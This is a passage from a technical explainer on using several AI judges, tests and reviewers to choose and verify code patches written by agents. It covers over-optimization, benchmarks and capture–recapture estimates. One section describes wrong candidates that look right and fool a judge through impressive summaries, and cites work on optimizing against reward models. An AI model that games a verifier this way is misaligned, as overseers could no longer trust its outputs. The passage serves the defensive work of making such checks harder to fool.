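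The combined method uses each verifier where it is stronger. The judge first discards all but its highest-scoring patches, which limits the damage a bad test can do. Existing tests then remove patches that break something that used to work. Among the rest, the patch that passes the most new tests wins, and the judge's score breaks ties:

final score = number of new tests passed + judge's score

Since the judge's score can't exceed 1, it can't outweigh a whole test.

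Jain and colleagues also found that better checking could improve results more than extra candidates. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. The test-writing runs were usually cheaper too.

*SWE-Master* (2026) chooses among candidate patches by having a model simulate the test runs instead of running the tests. As the number of patches grew, the share of bugs fixed rose steadily and stayed close to what perfect selection would have achieved. This could be useful when a project is hard to install and run. But if the simulator makes the same mistake about the code as the agent, it may predict a pass when the real tests would fail.

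For the refund change, the shop could run all eight candidates against the fake payment provider and discard those that count a refund twice. A judge told to check who can press the button could then compare the rest. If none has the permission check, the judge should be able to reject them all.

### Candidates that only look right

A judge that gives finer scores can do better than the 66% in the earlier example. Choosing the highest score from a larger pool works like setting a higher pass mark, and precision rises if correct candidates are more likely than incorrect ones to reach it. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain an incorrect candidate that the judge greatly overrates.

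Suppose 30% of candidates are right, 69% are wrong and score below the right ones, and 1% are wrong but score above everything else, perhaps because of an impressive summary and a long list of passing tests. The judge picks a right candidate if the pool contains at least one and none of the high-scoring wrong ones. With n candidates, the probability is 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

A second judge can help if the system ranks each candidate by the lower of its two scores, since a deceptive candidate then has to fool both. The table shows the chance of picking a correct candidate in three cases. In the middle column, half of the candidates that fool the first judge also fool the second. In the last column, the judges' errors are unrelated, so only one candidate in 10,000 fools both.

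| Candidates | One judge | Two judges, half of errors shared | Two judges, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 64% | 65% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 92% | 97% |
| 30 | 74% | 86% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 97% |

With one judge, the best number of candidates is about ten. Beyond that, adding candidates is more likely to produce a bad answer that the judge overrates than a better answer. Researchers call this over-optimization. Stroebl and colleagues cite Leo Gao and colleagues (2022), who found that optimizing too hard against a reward model can make the real results worse.

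Adding judges delays the decline, but if they share some errors, a large enough pool of attempts will contain a bad one that they all rate highly. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining reward models reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because some errors were common to all the models. Combinations worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning.

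The 1% in the example is invented, and real judges may overrate such candidates more or less often. A team can check for this problem by running its judge on old tasks with known answers and plotting how often the judge chooses correctly against the number of candidates. If the curve turns downward, the team should use fewer candidates or improve the judge.

The winner's score tends to be too high because picking the top-scoring candidate favors those the judge overrated, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. A verifier that played no part in the choice can give a fairer assessment. For the refund change, the shop could hold back one end-to-end test and run it only on the winner.

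### Using parts of the losing candidates

Choosing a single winner discards anything useful in the other candidates. One agent might have written the best retry logic while another was the only one to add a permission check. A further agent could combine the two, the way the final step of some of Anthropic's workflows merges the outputs of parallel agents.

Merging can produce a correct output even when every candidate is wrong, so coverage is no longer an upper limit. It could help with the refund change if each candidate had a different fault. Research reports may be even better suited, since adding a missing source often doesn't require changing the rest.

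But the judge has not evaluated the merged version. Code that worked in one candidate may depend on something that differs in the other. For example, the permission check might read the employee's role from a field that the other agent renamed. The merging agent may also copy a fault from a losing candidate along with the useful part. The shop should run every test again on the merged change, have the judge compare it with the original winner, and keep the original unless the merged version is better.

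## Comparing the arrangements at equal cost

The web shop can't afford every arrangement on every change. The same few dollars could pay for another run of its verifier, a verifier with a lens, a review by another company's model, part of another attempt at the task, or an agent that writes and runs tests. The best choice depends largely on the kind of error the change is likely to contain.

### Four kinds of error

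A random slip is a mistake that the agent would probably not repeat on another attempt, such as the double-counted refund. An overlooked aspect is something the agent never considered, such as who may press the refund button. Models can also share a misconception. For instance, most might assume that the payment provider ignores a repeated refund request, when this provider pays out twice. The whole approach may also be wrong. After a timeout, it may be safer to ask the provider whether the refund went through than to send it again.

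The table rates how well each arrangement deals with each kind of error. "Argued" marks the ratings that rest on argument alone.

| Kind of error | Repeating the check | Lenses | Other models | Choosing among candidates | Executed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Overlooked aspect | Poor | Good (argued) | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Misconception shared by models | Poor | Fair (argued) | Poor | Poor | Good (argued) |
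| Wrong overall approach | Poor (argued) | Fair (argued) | Fair (argued) | Good (argued) | Fair (argued) |

Slips are the easiest errors to catch because whether a verifier notices one is mostly luck, so another run has a fair chance of finding what the last one missed, as with the middle group in the 100-error example. Another company's model should do at least as well, and in Song's experiment it found more planted errors than a repeat review did. Agents rarely slip in the same place every time, so parallel attempts also help, and these raised success on coding tasks in the study by Li, Ming and colleagues. A test exposes any slip that changes a result it checks. Lenses rate lower because a slip can fall outside all of them, and in Rajan's revised paper repeated runs did better than specialists.

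Most of these methods fail when an aspect has been overlooked. Five runs have only a 10% chance of catching the unprotected refund button. Repeated attempts by one model tend to miss the same thing. Using another model can help, as it did on some of paddo's changes, but every model failed on one change. Agents also don't test what they haven't thought of, which fits the poor test coverage that Hamdi and colleagues often found behind wrong code. A lens should work well once somebody has named the aspect. That rating rests on argument alone, because the experiments with models mostly tested broad roles or overall verdicts, and the experiments with human inspectors gave conflicting results.

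Repeated runs don't correct a shared misconception, because every run starts from the same belief. The items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong suggest that other models often share it too. Kim and colleagues found that choosing among candidates also fails when the judge would have made the same mistake. Correcting the misconception requires information from outside the models. A lens can supply it by sending a verifier to the provider's documentation, and a test in the provider's own test system would show the double payout. A test against a fake provider written by the same agent would miss it, because the agent would program the fake to ignore repeated requests.

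When the approach is wrong, a reviewer can find many valid small faults without questioning the design. paddo's refund change, which went through many rounds of review, may be an example. Parallel attempts look most promising for this problem, because one agent may choose a better design and the judge can compare it with the others. But experiments count solved tasks without separating bad designs from small mistakes, so they don't show this directly. A lens can direct a reviewer to question the design, much as RETRACE works out from a patch which problem it solves. Another company's model may prefer a different design, though it still starts from the finished change. An end-to-end test helps only if it reproduces the situation in which the design fails.

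Products increasingly mix these methods. Copilot already pools several reviewers, and it now also runs a broader set of command-line tools to validate the code it reviews, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026).

### Two models for three dollars

GitHub has also compared one model with two on a fixed budget, testing GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both at a high reasoning setting, on its ReviewBench benchmark. Pogorelec reports that at $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs and the two models together caught 66.2%, which means the pair missed about an eighth fewer.

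The one-model setup probably already used several reviewers. In GitHub's tests of its Balanced tier, three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol plus a referee cost a median of $1.18, so $3 should pay for more than one run. In that case, the 4.9 points are what the shop would gain by replacing some repeat runs with another model. If the one-model setup was a single run, part of the gain could come from having a second reviewer.

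According to 송, GitHub's explanation is that mixed setups can include one-model setups, so the best mixed setup never scores lower than the best one-model setup. Luck can therefore only help the mixed setup, because the best of a larger collection tends to be one that happened to do well on the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark contains 200 critical bugs, which would make the gap about ten bugs. If the mixed setup caught 20 bugs that the one-model setup missed, and missed ten that it caught, the difference would have a standard error of about 5.5 bugs. The true gain could then be close to zero or as large as about 20 bugs. Choosing both setups on half of the changes and comparing them on the other half would remove the advantage from selection.

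GitHub estimates that Balanced, which uses three reviewers, has a recall of only 61%. In GitHub's introductory example, three reviewers that each have 60% recall would together find 94% of bugs if their misses were unrelated. If the misses of Balanced's reviewers were unrelated and the referee rejected no real bugs, each reviewer would find just 27% of bugs alone. More likely, each finds more than that, and they miss many of the same bugs. 송 reports that the benefit of repeating the same reviewer declines from the third run on.

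GitHub concludes more broadly that, at the same price, several small reviewers using complementary models often do better than one stronger model. The $3 result supports the claim about complementary models, but doesn't test small models against large ones.

### Where the answer key comes from

A recall of 66.2% means that the reviewers found 66.2% of the critical bugs in the benchmark's answer key. Zhou and Carderera de Diego describe ReviewBench as an open benchmark of representative pull requests with "multi-source ground truth" and calibrated evaluation. Its 219 changes come from open-source projects. An answer key drawn from several sources should be more complete than one reviewer's comments, but the mix of sources can greatly affect the score.

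Suppose an answer key lists 100 bugs, some reported by earlier AI reviewers and the rest by people. A new model finds 80% of the AI-reported bugs and 25% of the human-reported ones. If AI reviewers reported 70 of the bugs, the model's recall is 63.5%. If they reported 30, its recall is 41.5%, although the model is no worse at reviewing.

A key written mostly by AI would also leave out bugs that every model misses, so missing them would not lower any setup's score. The key could favor a mixed panel if the panel's two models had helped write it. If Copilot's own reviews supplied much of the key, GitHub would partly be testing whether Copilot can find the same bugs again. The 66.2% is therefore more useful for comparing setups than for estimating what share of critical bugs Copilot finds in real code.

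Scores against human answer keys can be much lower. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests in which people had marked the issues. The models found 15% to 31% of those issues when they saw only the changed lines. The answer key is only one possible reason for the difference from GitHub's figures, because Kumar's test also dates from March, restricts what the models can see, and counts every issue people flagged rather than only critical bugs. To avoid missing context, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,000 manually verified pull requests that gives reviewers the full project.

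Human review comments need filtering before they can serve as an answer key. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a separate benchmark that is also called ReviewBench. It found raw review comments too noisy because many were questions or minor complaints. LangChain used a model to flag the weak ones, then checked the rest by hand and kept those that identified a real, specific problem introduced by the change. An answer key built this way still omits bugs that no person noticed, so a verifier that finds one gets no credit and may be charged with a false alarm.

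### What the price leaves out

The 61.3% and 66.2% figures measure only recall, so the setup with higher recall might also produce more false alarms. Someone has to read those, so two reviews that each cost $3 can create very different amounts of work, and the reader's time can cost more than the models.

In a security study by Forescout, which Pogorelec also describes, automated analysis of networking software took about ten hours and produced 312 distinct candidate vulnerabilities. Testing and reviewing them took about 80 more hours, or about 15 minutes per candidate, and 99 were real. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, each false alarm costs about $25, more than three times as much as GitHub's most expensive review. Ordinary review comments are usually quicker to check than vulnerabilities, but a false alarm that takes two minutes to check still costs more than $3.

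Arrangements that cost the same can also differ in waiting time. Parallel reviewers finish when the slowest one does, so adding more of them raises the price much faster than the delay. Rounds of review and repair must run one after another, so each round adds to the delay. The web shop may accept a longer wait for a change to its refund code but not for a change to a button's color.

### More attempts or more checks

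The shop can also divide its budget between writing candidates and checking them. Suppose a candidate costs $3 to write and $1 per check. As in the earlier example, 30% of candidates are right, and each check passes 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. The shop uses the first candidate that passes. For $12, it could buy three candidates with one check each, or two candidates with three checks each and a majority vote deciding whether each one passes.

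| How the shop spends $12 | Right output | Wrong output | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attempts, one check each | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Two attempts, three checks with unrelated errors | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| Two attempts, three checks that always agree | 43% | 22% | 35% |

The shop should buy the third attempt if a wrong output does no more harm than no output. If a wrong output does as much harm as a right one does good, three checks with unrelated errors are clearly better. But if the checks always agree, the third attempt is better in both cases.

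*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studied the same choice for reasoning problems. Its verifiers write out their reasoning before scoring a solution, and can check each solution several times. The study found that as the budget increases, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times faster than the number of checks per solution. If both numbers follow power laws and checking uses most of the budget, then a budget ten times as large should go toward four to five times as many solutions and a little over twice as many checks of each.

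This rule covers only how to spend a growing budget. With few calls, choosing the most common answer beat the aspect verifiers of Lifshitz and colleagues, which did better only with many calls. The rule also may not apply to coding agents, because an agent's attempt can cost far more than a check.

In *R2E-Gym*, extra runs of the test-writing agent helped more than extra patches and usually cost less. In Iyengar's 2026 tests, extra checks improved the final choices on science questions but hardly changed them on mathematics problems. A team should therefore add attempts when its agent rarely produces a correct candidate, and improve its checks when correct candidates exist but the judge fails to choose them.

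### Planting errors

The shop can settle most of these questions with a test on its own code, using planted errors or old bugs.

Qodo, which sells AI code review, planted 580 errors in 100 real, merged pull requests. Its product scored higher than seven competitors, with an F1 score of 60.1%, but the result is less impressive because Qodo made the benchmark. Qodo acknowledges in *AI code review benchmarks* that planted errors may differ from those developers naturally make. The test also has almost six errors per pull request, probably more than most finished changes contain. Precision will therefore look better than it would in daily use, because a reviewer has more real errors to find for each correct line it might wrongly flag.

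Greptile, which also sells AI code review, used real bugs instead. It traced each of 50 old bug fixes back to the change that had introduced the bug. A reviewer succeeds if it comments on that bug, and unrelated false alarms don't affect its score. The company Augment later added errors to this set that people found by reading the changes. Old bugs are more realistic than planted ones, but they include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If the code is public, a model may also have seen the fix during training.

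A mixture makes sense for the web shop. It could take 20 old bugs from its incident records and have its developers plant 20 more, with one error in each of 40 changes. The developers should choose the planted errors themselves, because a model would probably choose errors that models usually check for. Another 40 changes that the shop believes are sound would show how often each verifier raises a false alarm. Nothing given to the verifiers should reveal which changes contain errors.

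### Dropping one verifier at a time

Each verifier then reviews all 80 changes in a fresh context, and the shop records a 1 for each known error the verifier finds and a 0 for each one it misses. Kohli kept a similar record for *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, with a row of 1,000 ones and zeros for each judge.

The record gives each verifier's recall and the correlation between any two verifiers. Let a be the number of errors that both verifiers find, b and c the numbers that only one or only the other finds, and d the number that both miss. The correlation is

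φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose two runs of the shop's general verifier both find 17 of the 40 errors, each finds two more alone, and both miss 19. The correlation between their results is (17 × 19 − 2 × 2) / (19 × 21) = 0.80. The shop also tests its permissions verifier and another company's model. Together, these two and the two general verifier runs find 30 errors.

| Verifier | Errors found | Recall | Correlation with general run A | Errors lost without it |
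|---|---|---|---|---|
| General verifier, run A | 19 | 47.5% | | 1 |
| General verifier, run B | 19 | 47.5% | 0.80 | 1 |
| Another company's model | 21 | 52.5% | 0.50 | 4 |
| Permissions verifier | 5 | 12.5% | −0.36 | 4 |

The last column comes from a leave-one-out test, which removes one verifier and recounts the errors found by the other three, without any new model runs. The permissions verifier finds far fewer errors than the others, but removing it lowers the pooled count by as much as removing the other company's model. If every run costs the same, the shop can drop run B, save a quarter of the money and still catch 29 errors.

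The shop should not then drop run A for the same reason. Each general run seems to add almost nothing while the other is on the panel, but if both are removed, the panel finds only 25 errors. The shop should therefore repeat the test after every removal. With four verifiers, it can check all 15 possible panels. The best pairs find 25 errors, compared with 21 for the two general runs.

The count must apply the real system's rule, such as requiring two votes or using a referee, to each smaller panel, and it should include false alarms as well as errors. Kohli calculated the effective number of votes for every possible subset of the nine voting judges. Subsets of five averaged 1.96 effective votes, and adding the other four judges raised this by only 0.22.

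With 40 errors, the shop can identify a very poor verifier but can't reliably tell two similar ones apart. A recall near 50% has a standard error of about eight points, so an advantage of three or four errors could be luck. Kohli measured this kind of uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 items from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. Over 10,000 draws, 95% of the results fell between 2.07 and 2.31 effective votes. The shop can do the same with its 40 errors, though its range will be much wider. It should also rerun the panel a few times, since each verifier may find different errors next time.

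### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The shop has no list of the bugs in new code, but it can roughly estimate how many two reviewers missed from the overlap between their findings. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real errors in a large change, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The reviewer with 15 findings caught ten of the other's 20, which suggests a recall of 50%. Its 15 findings should then be half of all the errors, so the estimated total is

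20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, which leaves five that neither reviewer found.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. Suppose the change contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer can detect. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still five unseen errors, but the true number is 25. The reviewers' recalls are then 40% and 30%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.36. Kohli measured a higher average correlation, 0.39, so an ordinary amount of shared error can reduce the estimate to a fifth of the true number.

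The 40 known errors in the shop's test show how far off the method can be:

| Pair of verifiers | Different errors found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General verifier, runs A and B | 21 | 21 | 40 |
| General run A and another company's model | 25 | 27 | 40 |
| Another company's model and permissions verifier | 25 | 105 | 40 |

The two general runs find so many of the same errors that the estimate implies almost none are left, but 19 remain. For the last pair, the estimate is too high because the permissions verifier looks for errors that the other model tends to miss. The pair has only one error in common, which gives an estimate of 21 × 5 / 1 = 105.

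False alarms also raise the estimate, since they usually appear on only one list. If four of the 15 findings in the first example were false and none were on the other list, the estimated total would fall from 30 to 22 (20 × 11 / 10). The shop has to remove false alarms and match differently worded reports of the same bug before counting.

With two general reviewers, the estimate of unseen errors is best treated as a rough minimum. An estimate of ten is a good reason to keep checking the refund change, but an estimate of zero is not enough to approve it.
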